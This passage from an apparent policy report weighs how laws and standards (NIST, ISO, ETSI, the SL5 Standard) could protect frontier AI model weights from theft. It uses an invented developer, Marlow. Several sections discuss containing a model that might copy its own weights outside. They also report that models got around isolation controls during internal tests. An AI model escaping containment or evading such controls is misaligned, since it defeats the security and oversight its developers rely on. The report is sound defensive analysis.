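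The need for secrecy is only a limited objection to checklists, because RAND's benchmarks are already public. An attacker would learn more from the exact settings, such as the amount of data that triggers an alarm. A law can publicly require the control and leave the settings to a confidential document. Publishing a target can also help attackers. If Marlow announces that it defends against OC3 but not OC4, state groups learn that it has not planned for them.

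### Whether controls and certificates go with fewer breaches

Legislators have good reason to accept a checklist's faults if companies that follow it suffer clearly fewer breaches. Research on ordinary companies gives checklists some support, though less than their advocates suggest.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020–21 to study 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. Firms with more controls reported more incidents, because attractive targets buy more protection and many firms buy it only after an attack. To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues treated a firm's statement that it had fully implemented the directive as a sign that it had invested before the period in question. On this basis, six basic controls, including software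 updates and two-factor authentication, lowered the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% at the firms most at risk.

The effect is large but uncertain. The p-value is 0.09, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about five. Firms reported their own controls and incidents, and "incident" included failed attempts. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm. A vigilant firm probably runs its controls better, so some of the effect attributed to the controls may come from vigilance. Among firms with all six controls, the raw figures show that 47% of those that had fully implemented the directive reported an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. The researchers attribute the gap to timing, but it could also reflect how well each group ran its controls.

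How well a company runs its controls is central to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), the largest review of this evidence. It covers 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Reducing the attack surface (the number of places where an outsider can try to get in) had the strongest link with fewer incidents. Installing security updates quickly came second. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that used "hardening" techniques, such as switching off unneeded functions, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. The figure for multifactor authentication was 1.44, the lowest of the controls Marsh tested.

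Yet a Microsoft study in the same review found that multifactor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the benefit is lost when an organisation introduces the measure unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Data from two other insurers also support looking at specifics. Coalition found that organisations using software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. At-Bay recorded claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers, against 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email.

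Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion has better support than the second. Most of the studies show only correlations, many come from companies that sell security or insurance, and researchers tend to study what they can see from outside a network. This evidence doesn't rule out a mandate that specifies how to run a control. Marsh found fewer claims among organisations that fixed severe flaws within seven days, which a law could require. Woods and Seymour object that deadlines waste effort, since about 95% of known flaws are never exploited. They prefer the US government's approach of publishing a catalogue of flaws that attackers are actually using. A law could combine the two approaches by setting a deadline for fixing flaws in the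 catalogue.

Certification schemes have produced more impressive figures. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have measures in five technical areas. Its basic certificate requires a verified self-assessment, and the "Plus" version adds independent testing. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, but did not explain how this was calculated. An earlier figure of 80% compared organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). That is a better comparison, but it doesn't account for the possibility that organisations that seek certification were more careful to begin with. This may well be the case, since The Record reported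 that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate.

The government's own evaluation can't settle this. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, which measures opinion. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls without the scheme, though the evaluation notes that they may be overconfident.

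A laboratory study of the scheme, which sampled 200 known flaws, gave a still higher figure. It found that 137 of the flaws could affect at least one of four hypothetical companies, and that the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour point out that the study chose the flaws at random, whereas real attackers pick the ones that work, and that it assumed companies install updates promptly.

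Outside audits may add some information. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, listed companies report on their internal controls. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) found in a statistical model that effective controls under section 302 of the Act were associated with 2.88% fewer breaches, and a negative finding under section 404, which involves costlier procedures, with about 8.5% more. These differences are small, and security is only a small part of what such audits cover. Gandal and colleagues cite mixed results on whether ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used certificate for managing information security, improved technical security at Norwegian electricity grid operators.

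### From ordinary firms to state attackers

All this evidence is about attackers who mostly want money and will take it from whichever company is easiest to rob. Cyber Essentials is explicitly meant for common, unsophisticated attacks, which puts it around OC1 and OC2. Someone who wants M's weights has to get into Marlow or wherever else they are stored, and will keep trying after the easy methods fail.

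Controls protect less well against attackers who target a particular victim. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Google accounts in which multifactor authentication tied to a device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, so targeted attacks got through four times as often. Few of those attackers are likely to have had the resources of an OC4 operation. Prompt updates also help less against leading state groups, because updates fix known flaws and RAND expects these groups to know of many that the software's makers have not discovered.

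The data also miss undetected thefts of weights, the outcome that matters most here. A company that doesn't notice a theft makes no insurance claim and reports no incident in surveys, so a study could count it as secure. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The finding about attack surface is the most likely to carry over, because it agrees with RAND's reasoning about much stronger attackers. RAND calls aggressive reduction of the attack surface the key theme of SL3, and at SL4 it calls for leaving so little that experts can check it by hand. RAND's experts also agreed overwhelmingly that modern, well-run basic infrastructure matters at every level. The company studies offer much less guidance on insiders, since most of them measured defences against outsiders.

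Field data and broad expert agreement both support a list of default controls for SL1 and SL2, especially if the list specifies how quickly and how widely to apply them. At SL3, the default controls against insiders depend mainly on expert judgement. At SL4 and SL5, the legal duty should be to meet the objective, because there is almost no field data and the experts disagree.

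## Checking whether general security standards already protect weights

A drafter who wants a list of default controls can borrow from standards that companies and auditors already know. Most of these standards deal with office networks, customer records and government files, so the drafter has to check whether they also cover the ways weights can leave a company.

### What a certificate or report means

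A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should manage its security, but the organisation decides how strong that security should be. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known example, a company chooses which parts of its business to cover, assesses the risks to its information and picks controls to reduce them. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. A certificate means that an outside auditor found this process working within the chosen scope, not that the company could keep out any particular attacker. Marlow, the invented developer of model M, could hold a valid certificate for its customer service even if the computers that train M are outside its scope.

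ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A certificate means the company has a process for managing matters such as its AI's effects on people and the quality of its data. A company could do all this well and still store its weights insecurely.

A control catalogue lists individual security measures. The main American one is NIST's SP 800-53, which gives each control a code. AC-6, for example, is least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access their work requires. A number in brackets marks an extension, so SC-7(10) is the tenth extension of SC-7, which protects the boundary of a network. Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes three baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

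Organisations that claim to have implemented the same baseline can have very different systems, because each may drop a control that doesn't suit it, substitute one that gives comparable protection, and set values the baseline leaves open, such as how often to run a test, provided it records its reasons. But NIST considers it inappropriate to drop controls that relate to federal legal requirements, and accepts that a law may set the open values. Congress could therefore turn an optional control into a fixed duty by naming it and specifying its values.

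RAND's SL3 benchmark includes SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors' systems that handle controlled unclassified information. This is government information that is sensitive but not secret. NIST intends federal agencies to impose the rules through contracts. A commercial model's weights are not normally this kind of information, so a developer could comply fully on the computers that hold government files and do nothing to protect its weights. Including the rules in the benchmark helps only if the developer also applies them to the systems that hold weights.

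FedRAMP adapts NIST's baselines for cloud services sold to federal agencies and requires an independent assessment. An approval applies to the service the agencies use. So if Marlow sold access to M through an approved service, the approval would cover the copy of M that answers the agencies' requests, but not necessarily the copies that Marlow's researchers use.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a service company describes, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. A type 2 report is therefore useful evidence, given Woods and Seymour's conclusion that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one. But the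 company chooses which system the auditor examines and writes the description of it. If Marlow can meet the criteria without limiting outgoing data, the auditor will have no such limit to test.

### Standards written for AI

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from the design of an AI system to its disposal. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks what a company must do to follow the code and creates no legal duty. The government always meant it to become the basis of an international standard at ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. In April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced the first version, a technical specification with 72 provisions under the same 13 principles.

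ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, turned the specification into a full European Standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. National adoption doesn't make the standard law. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation linked to it. Following the standard therefore doesn't appear to give a company any formal credit under the AI Act.

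The UK code and the ETSI standard mention weights only in one shared provision, which says that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. Neither text specifies what the protections should be proportionate to. Under another provision, organisations that operate AI systems choose controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk. A frontier developer that runs its own model counts as an operator, so this provision has the same problem that RAND saw in frameworks that let each organisation define its own requirements.

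An assessor would also struggle to test compliance with "proportionate". The UK government commissioned a security architect, John Sotiropoulos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The guide includes model theft among the threats that the measures should reduce, but leaves methods of verifying compliance to standards bodies. ETSI has a separate specification for verification, TS 104 216, but it evaluates systems against the same provisions, so it can't supply a level of protection that they lack.

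NIST is working on control overlays for AI. A control overlay selects controls from a general catalogue and adapts them for a particular use. The SL5 standard applies the same method to RAND's highest security level. NIST's project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" in the name with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and the abbreviation became COSIS.

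Progress on NIST's control overlays for AI has been slow. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists model weights among the components the overlays should address. As of 20 October 2026, the page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

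The volume for AI developers matters most for weights, but it is still a proposal. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a way to connect SP 800-53 with two documents NIST has already written for developers, one that identifies the security-critical parts of a model and a draft on managing misuse.

The January outline covers a different group, companies that use predictive AI to forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. It assumes that these companies already have the moderate baseline, though NIST intends to revisit this. It then adds SC-7(10), a control for preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). This control could help protect weights, but NIST is mostly concerned here with outsiders who extract information by using the deployed model. The outline suggests that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training. That is plausible for a tool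 that sorts job applications, but it is probably wrong for a frontier developer, whose newest model in training may be its most capable, so the developer overlay should not make the same assumption.

NIST is also preparing a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security outcomes for organisations. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) aims to rank those outcomes for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The profile may help a company decide what to work on first, but as voluntary guidance it sets no minimum for an assessor to enforce.

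ISO/IEC 27090, which was still in draft in 2025, is guidance on security threats to AI systems. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an auditor could not certify a company against it.

The European Commission has asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. That request concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. A different part of the Act covers frontier developers' general-purpose models, and the EU has a code of practice for that part with its own list of controls. ETSI planned to compare its own programme with the Act's requirements and look for gaps, according to workshop slides by Cadzow.

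### Running the check

Six protections matter particularly for weights:

- A register of every copy.
- A limit on bulk outflow, which makes use of the file's great size.
- A small number of people with direct access.
- Protection in memory while the model is running, when encryption of the stored file no longer helps.
- Vetting of insiders, both before they get access and afterwards.
- Containment of the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

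The last one is less far-fetched than it may sound, because OpenAI's models have already got around isolation controls during internal tests. The models did not copy themselves out, but the same weakness in the controls could have helped a model that tried.

For each protection, the drafter finds the closest clause in the standard and checks whether it requires a company to act. The drafter then asks whether a company that followed the clause exactly could still lose its weights in the way the protection is meant to prevent.

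NIST's moderate and high baselines include SC-7(5), which restricts where data can go but does not limit bulk outflow. It blocks network connections unless the organisation has approved them. csf.tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* explains that it applies to outgoing as well as incoming traffic. If Marlow approved a connection to a company that stores its backups, a thief who gained control of that connection could send out all two terabytes of M in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Marlow would still have complied with SC-7(5).

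SC-7(10) is closer to the need. It requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency the organisation sets, according to Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*. None of NIST's three baselines includes it, but FedRAMP's high baseline does, as ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows. Even there, the control sets no maximum volume, and it would let Marlow test once every three years unless someone else fixed the frequency.

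The table applies the same check to all six protections. "Requires" means a company following the standard must do something that at least partly serves the need. "Permits" means the measure is available but optional, and "silent" means the standard doesn't address it. ISO/IEC 27001 is marked "permits" because a company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

| Protection | NIST SP 800-53 and its baselines | ISO/IEC 27001, annex A | ETSI EN 304 223 (UK code in brackets) |
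|---|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Requires an inventory of components (CM-8, all baselines) and a record of where information is (CM-12, moderate and high) | Permits (5.9) | Requires an inventory of assets: 5.2.1-1 (5.1) |
| Limit on bulk outflow | Permits (SC-7(10), in no baseline); FedRAMP High requires it | Permits (8.12) | Silent |
| Few people with direct access | Requires least privilege (AC-6, moderate and high) | Permits (8.2, 8.3) | Requires access control and least privilege: 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-3 (6.1, 6.3) |
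| Protection in memory during use | Requires separation of running programs (SC-39, all baselines; SC-4, moderate and high) | Silent | Silent |
| Vetting of insiders | Requires screening of staff (PS-3, all baselines) and of developers (SA-21, high) | Permits (6.1) | Silent |
| Containment of the model | Permits confined environments (CM-7(6), in no baseline) | Silent | Requires limits on an AI system's permissions: 5.1.2-6 (2.6) |

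SP 800-171 derives from the moderate baseline and has broadly the same gaps. SOC 2 has no column because its coverage depends on the controls each company describes.

Several of the entries marked "requires" are weaker than they look. CM-8 produces a list of machines and software, so Marlow could list every server correctly and still not know that an engineer had left a copy of M on one of them. CM-12 is better because it records where particular information is and who can access it. The organisation chooses which information this covers, but a law could specify model weights. The inventory in the ETSI standard covers "assets", which should include weights but need not include each copy.

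Least privilege doesn't limit the number of people with access. If all 40 of Marlow's authorised staff need the weights for their work, all 40 can have them. Cutting that number might mean reorganising the work so that fewer people need direct access. SP 800-53 also has a control, AC-3(2), that requires two people to approve an action, but none of the baselines include it.

The memory controls in SP 800-53 protect against other programs more than against the people who run the machine. SC-39 keeps running programs apart, and SC-4 stops one user from reading data another left in shared memory. An administrator who controls the whole computer could still read the weights while the model runs. Preventing this requires processors that keep data encrypted in memory, a technique called confidential computing. The closest match in SP 800-53 is SC-39(1), an optional and less specific control on hardware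 separation.

Every NIST baseline requires organisations to screen staff, yet NIST says the baselines do not address insider threats. These positions are consistent if screening is meant only as a basic precaution. A check before hiring may reveal a criminal record, but it can't reveal a bribe the person accepts three years later. SP 800-53 includes an insider threat programme, PM-12, which organisations set up separately from any baseline. The ETSI standard requires security training for staff but has no provision on screening them.

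The ETSI standard does best on containment. It requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. NIST's January outline similarly extends least privilege to AI agents and suggests that each automated service reach only particular model files. Both deal with access that someone has chosen to grant. A model that uses a software flaw to give itself more access is a different problem, because the developer must treat it as an attacker already inside its systems.

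### Missing controls and missing attackers

Three of the gaps are controls that none of these standards includes: a cap on the volume of data leaving the weight store, encryption of weights in memory, and containment of a model that tries to escape. A drafter would have to write these controls or take them from a source designed for weights, such as RAND's benchmarks.

Suitable controls exist for the register, access and vetting, but the standards don't settle how strictly to apply them. How strict they need to be depends on the attacker. A single background check might deter an opportunistic thief. If a foreign intelligence service might recruit a member of staff, Marlow would need to repeat its checks and watch for unusual behaviour. A standard that doesn't specify which attacker to expect leaves Marlow to decide how strict to be.

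Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the ETSI standard specifies how strong an attacker a company should withstand. NIST says its baselines don't address advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers who keep trying over a long period. It considers additional controls likely necessary where such attackers or malicious insiders are a concern. The "high" in NIST's "high baseline" refers to the damage a breach would do, not the strength of the attacker. A company can therefore implement every control in that baseline without having planned for the insiders of SL3 or the state groups of SL4.

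The catalogue contains many of the additional controls. Several are in no baseline, including exercises in which testers imitate real attackers (CA-8(2)), active searches for intruders who have avoided detection (RA-10), sweeps for listening devices (RA-6), protection against eavesdropping on electronic signals (PE-19) and searches for unauthorised copies of the organisation's information elsewhere (AU-13(3)). Some of these correspond directly to attacks that RAND lists. An organisation has little reason to choose them until it decides, or is required by law to assume, that it faces attackers who would use those methods. NIST has written a supplement to SP 800-171 for advanced persistent threats, SP 800-172, but like SP 800-171 it is meant for government information held by contractors.

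Naming the attacker would also change how an assessor works. NIST notes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed each control separately, although the failure of one may not matter if others do the same job. It recommends grouping controls by the "capability" they provide together. For weights, that capability could be preventing an OC3 group, with or without an insider's help, from stealing a usable copy. An assessor could then judge whether a failed control would let that group steal one, instead of counting how many controls passed.

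For Marlow, a drafter could name OC3 as the attacker and start from the high baseline. CM-12 would have to record every copy of M's weights. SC-7(10) would require testing every three months, and AC-3(2) would require two people to approve any change to the software that guards the weights. The drafter would still need new wording for capping outgoing data, encrypting M in memory and containing M itself.

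## Turning the highest security level into written controls

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard starts from OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker, and ends in numbered controls, most of them from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. A drafter could follow the same steps for SL3 or SL4.

### Authors, users and target date

The task force began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as one of the US non-profit's projects, led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Thiergart and Reiner wrote the standard with four colleagues, and about 100 specialists from frontier developers, government and data-centre companies worked on the technical side. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and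 a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but state that being listed does not mean endorsing the text.

The standard is version 0.1 of a private group's draft and has no legal force. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the latest update to 4 June 2026 and invites comments on every control.

The authors wrote mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that a model at that stage is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, so states have strong reasons to steal it. They want frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and each developer to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They don't expect developers to work at SL5 today.

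This goal explains why the first revision concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce. A developer that decided in mid-2028 that it needed SL5 by the end of the year could change its software settings in time, but it couldn't build a shielded data centre or vet a large workforce from scratch. Chips take longest, because their makers have to add security features before sending the final design to the factory, and those features take years to develop.

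### How to build a control overlay

According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, any industry or other community with a shared interest can write a control overlay. The community can start from one of NIST's baselines or work without one. It chooses controls, adding, changing or dropping them as needed, fills in the values that the catalogue leaves open, and explains how each control applies to its kind of system. NIST also says, on an archived page, that an overlay should contain enough detail to justify the choices behind it.

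The SL5 standard is written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It reproduces NIST's wording for each control, then adds SL5's values and guidance. For example, one NIST control requires a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 standard sets those locations as every entrance and exit of the rooms that house protected systems. It uses this format because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and because an overlay shows exactly what SL5 adds.

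The standard contains 43 controls in 10 families. Of these, 42 come from SP 800-53 and one, an inventory of suppliers, from SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 active controls and extensions in the SP 800-53 catalogue, in 20 families, so the standard selects about 4% of them. Ten of the 43 controls contain little more than an instruction to the developer to apply SP 800-161.

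SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for some of the rules the authors wanted, mainly those on building construction. They put these rules in a separate chapter and based them on the US intelligence community's specifications for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive material. Such rooms need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and shielding that keeps electronic signals from leaking out.

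### Four requirements in detail

The standard describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Systems that directly read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", smaller areas of the network with stricter rules. All the equipment, and every place where staff can use the network, must be in a hardened "red zone".

The standard extends SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit is meant for cases where an intruder, or a model, has already got past every other defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever method they used.

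Suppose Marlow, the invented developer whose model M fills two terabytes, wants copying M to take at least five years, since an OC5 operation can last years. The cap would then be about 1.1 gigabytes a day, or 13 kilobytes a second, which is roughly 2,000 words of plain text every second. That is ample for a few hundred people reading answers, but tight if thousands of AI agents outside the enclave depend on M's output. The standard suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what others need. Compressing the output would also help, because text generally compresses better than weights. But thieves can compress the weights too, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out, so Marlow should base the cap on the smallest usable copy of M.

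An assessor would trace every channel out of the enclave, try to exceed the cap and check the arithmetic behind it. The assessor would also have to track the storage drives, because the standard allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media and a single drive could hold all of M. The standard leaves the size of the cap and the frequency of testing to the developer, so two developers could comply with very different limits.

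SC-49 deals with an attacker who controls the host, the ordinary computer an AI chip is attached to, and tries to read the weights from the chip's memory. NIST's text requires hardware to separate whichever "security domains" the organisation names. The standard names the chip and its host as those domains, and requires the chip to refuse access even to someone with full control of the host.

To check this, the standard uses another control, SR-5(2), which requires an organisation to assess new equipment before accepting it. Marlow would test a sample of its AI chips to confirm that they keep the host out, prove their identity correctly and reject unauthorised low-level software. An assessor would look at the results and repeat some of the tests. Sampling is a good way to find a faulty design, but it can easily miss a few sabotaged chips. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 are sabotaged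 and Marlow tests 100, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The standard therefore also requires physical inspection, using techniques such as X-rays.

Marlow might not be able to buy a suitable chip. When the standard appeared, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a protected area in the host's processor, and commercial chip makers did not promise protection against physical attack. A law imposing SC-49 in this form would have to give chip makers time to develop chips that meet it.

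A spy who taps the cable between two sites might know a secret flaw in the device that encrypts the traffic. SC-29 requires a diverse set of technologies for components the organisation selects. The standard applies this to encryption devices and requires at least two in a row on every link, from different suppliers, an idea taken from the NSA's "Rule of Two". If a spy had a 1% chance of defeating each device, and the chances were independent, the chance of defeating both would be one in 10,000. The benefit is smaller if the devices share a chip, a software library or an encryption method. An assessor would therefore check what is inside each device as well as its brand, and would also confirm that traffic stops if either one fails. Even several such devices might not protect a long-distance link from a leading state.

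PE-2(3) restricts unescorted access to guard against a technician who works for a foreign intelligence service and needs a few minutes alone with the equipment. NIST lets an organisation decide what entitles someone to enter without an escort, but the standard requires SenL-5, the highest of five clearance tiers that the task force designed for private companies. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times. Candidates for SenL-5 fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's and have their references interviewed, and the developer screens them again every 13 months. An assessor would compare door records with clearance files and look for any time when one person was alone inside.

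Taken literally, this rule would also cover researchers who use the network from an office, because that office is a red zone. Each of them would need either a constant escort or a clearance intended for people who look after weights. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a page of the web version, refers instead to unescorted access to weight enclaves, so the rule may be meant more narrowly. The page also offers developers a choice between the private tiers and a partnership in which the government does the vetting. It describes government vetting as stronger, and such vetting may become easier to get. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting as one way agencies can support AI companies. But Thiergart warned in 2025 that US clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff are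 not US citizens.

### Whether the controls add up to SL5

The authors explain most of the 43 controls individually, but they do not argue that the controls together would stop an OC5 operation. They don't match the controls to RAND's 38 attack vectors, identify the eight independent layers that RAND wants at SL5, or estimate how often an attack would succeed. A developer could therefore comply with the whole document without showing that it has reached SL5.

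The SL5 standard states that SL5 requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines in addition to its own. A mapping to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, is planned. The current text does not require a register of every copy of the weights. It also has no measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to escape, although several of its controls would make escape harder. An online tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, shows how later versions might be arranged, with a baseline for everyone and optional overlays for extra assumptions, such as treating AI as an insider threat or distrusting construction firms.

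The reasoning behind the controls varies greatly in strength. The limit on outgoing data is based on arithmetic and works against unknown methods of attack. The standard also requires developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, although it describes the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers, the kind that define SL5.

A legislator would find three further problems:

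- Each developer decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and a compulsory version would reward leaving models out.
- The protected network contains nothing that the public can reach. If Marlow also sold access to M, it would need a copy elsewhere, and an OC5 group would try to steal that one.
- The developer's own security chief or site manager certifies the buildings. The authors list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

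Requiring an outside assessor would easily fix the last of these problems. The problem of the public copy is harder to fix because a network without outside connections cannot serve customers. A law could reserve SL5 for models that a developer uses only internally and set a lower level for those it sells. It would then have to require a new assessment of what a thief could do with a model before the developer moves it from one group to the other.

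### Use and criticism so far

No frontier developer appears to have publicly adopted the standard, and detailed independent criticism of it is lacking. Some companies already take similar measures. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights, a practice that predates the standard. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, preparing another version of the standard and implementation guidance, and working with NIST and developers on voluntary industry standards. The mock data centres should provide evidence that the standard lacks, especially about how much its controls slow research. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether a developer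 could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review published shortly before the standard, independently supports this method. It concluded that the most common security standards were not designed for training frontier models, and it recommended overlays that start from NIST's high baseline. It also found that many ordinary controls assume a point in the network where a device can inspect traffic, which the connections between AI chips don't have. In such cases, changing a control's values isn't enough. Somebody has to design new hardware, as with memory isolation in the SL5 standard, or accept a different measure.

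### Overlays for SL3 and SL4

The same method can be used for lower security levels. CNSS's *Security Control Overlays Template* (2012), written for US national security systems, allows an overlay to be stricter or less strict than the baseline it adapts. A drafter would name OC3 or OC4 as the attacker, go through the attacks that RAND considers feasible for that class, and choose controls and values to stop them. For Marlow, part of the result might look like this. The SL3 and SL4 entries are illustrative.

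| Subject | SL3 overlay | SL4 overlay | SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing data, SC-7(10) | Software cap of 5 GB a day, tested every three months | Hardware cap of 2 GB a day, tested monthly | Hardware cap; developer sets its size and the testing frequency |
| Links between sites, SC-8(1) and SC-29 | One certified encryption device | Two, from different suppliers | Two, from different suppliers; no direct links between weight enclaves |
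| Entry without an escort, PE-2(3) | Screened staff | Screened staff, in pairs | SenL-5 staff, in pairs |
| AI chips, SC-49 | No requirement | Best isolation on commercial chips | Chip controls access to its own memory |

At these caps, copying M would take 400 days under the SL3 overlay and 1,000 days under the SL4 overlay. RAND expects the relevant operations to be shorter than either, though compression would reduce the margin. The SL3 column can be more definite than the SL5 column because developers can already buy everything in the SL3 column.

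A drafter could not get a complete SL3 text just by loosening the SL5 standard, because it leaves out most of the ordinary controls SL3 depends on. Those would have to come from the high baseline, with additions for weights. One addition should cover checkpoints, the snapshots developers save during training to recover from failures. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do too little to protect them.

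## Having industry groups write shared practices

The SL5 standard came from a non-profit that consulted frontier developers. Developers can also write shared security practices themselves through industry groups. These groups know a great deal about how companies protect weights, but they have little power to make companies improve their security.

### What a group can and cannot do

Members of an industry group can warn each other about an attack without making it public. Suppose an OC3 group attacks five developers in turn, with an independent 20% chance of success each time. It has about a 67% chance of stealing at least one model. If the first developer recognises the method and warns the other four, and the warning halves their risk, the chance falls to about 48%. A regulator could require the same warning by law, but a company might hesitate to report an attack if the report could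 be used as evidence against it.

Industry groups also have access to the engineers who run the systems and know which controls slow research. They can publish quickly too. The Coalition for Secure AI released at least seven documents between June 2025 and May 2026. In roughly the same period, NIST produced only a concept paper and an outline for its AI control overlays, although overlays have to be precise enough for an assessor to use.

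But a group cannot bind a company that doesn't join. In the earlier example of five developers, the one with a 30% yearly risk of theft might well stay out. A group can expel a member or withdraw its certificate, but the company keeps its models and probably most of its customers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members train frontier models, so it is the group with the most direct experience of protecting them. The Forum has a workstream on AI security and an information-sharing initiative. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes a separate effort to establish best practices for developers' safety frameworks.

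The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices draws on members' published information and on discussions with their security experts. The Forum recommends encrypting weights in storage, in backups and in transit, and monitoring staff accounts for unusual behaviour. It also goes further than NIST's baselines by recommending that critical tasks require two or more administrators to cooperate.

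The Forum cautions that its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations". It sets no minimum, but advises companies to build their own from existing lists, such as the Center for Internet Security's general set of controls. The brief treats insiders as a threat but does not specify how capable an attacker companies should be able to withstand, whether insider or outsider.

The brief covers only one of the six protections that matter particularly for weights, restricted access, and covers it only in part. It omits a register of every copy, a limit on bulk transfers out, protection in memory, background checks on staff and containment of the model. Marlow could follow every recommendation and still let a thief who controlled enough staff accounts send out the whole file. The Forum did present the brief as a starting point and planned later publications on practices specific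 to frontier models.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

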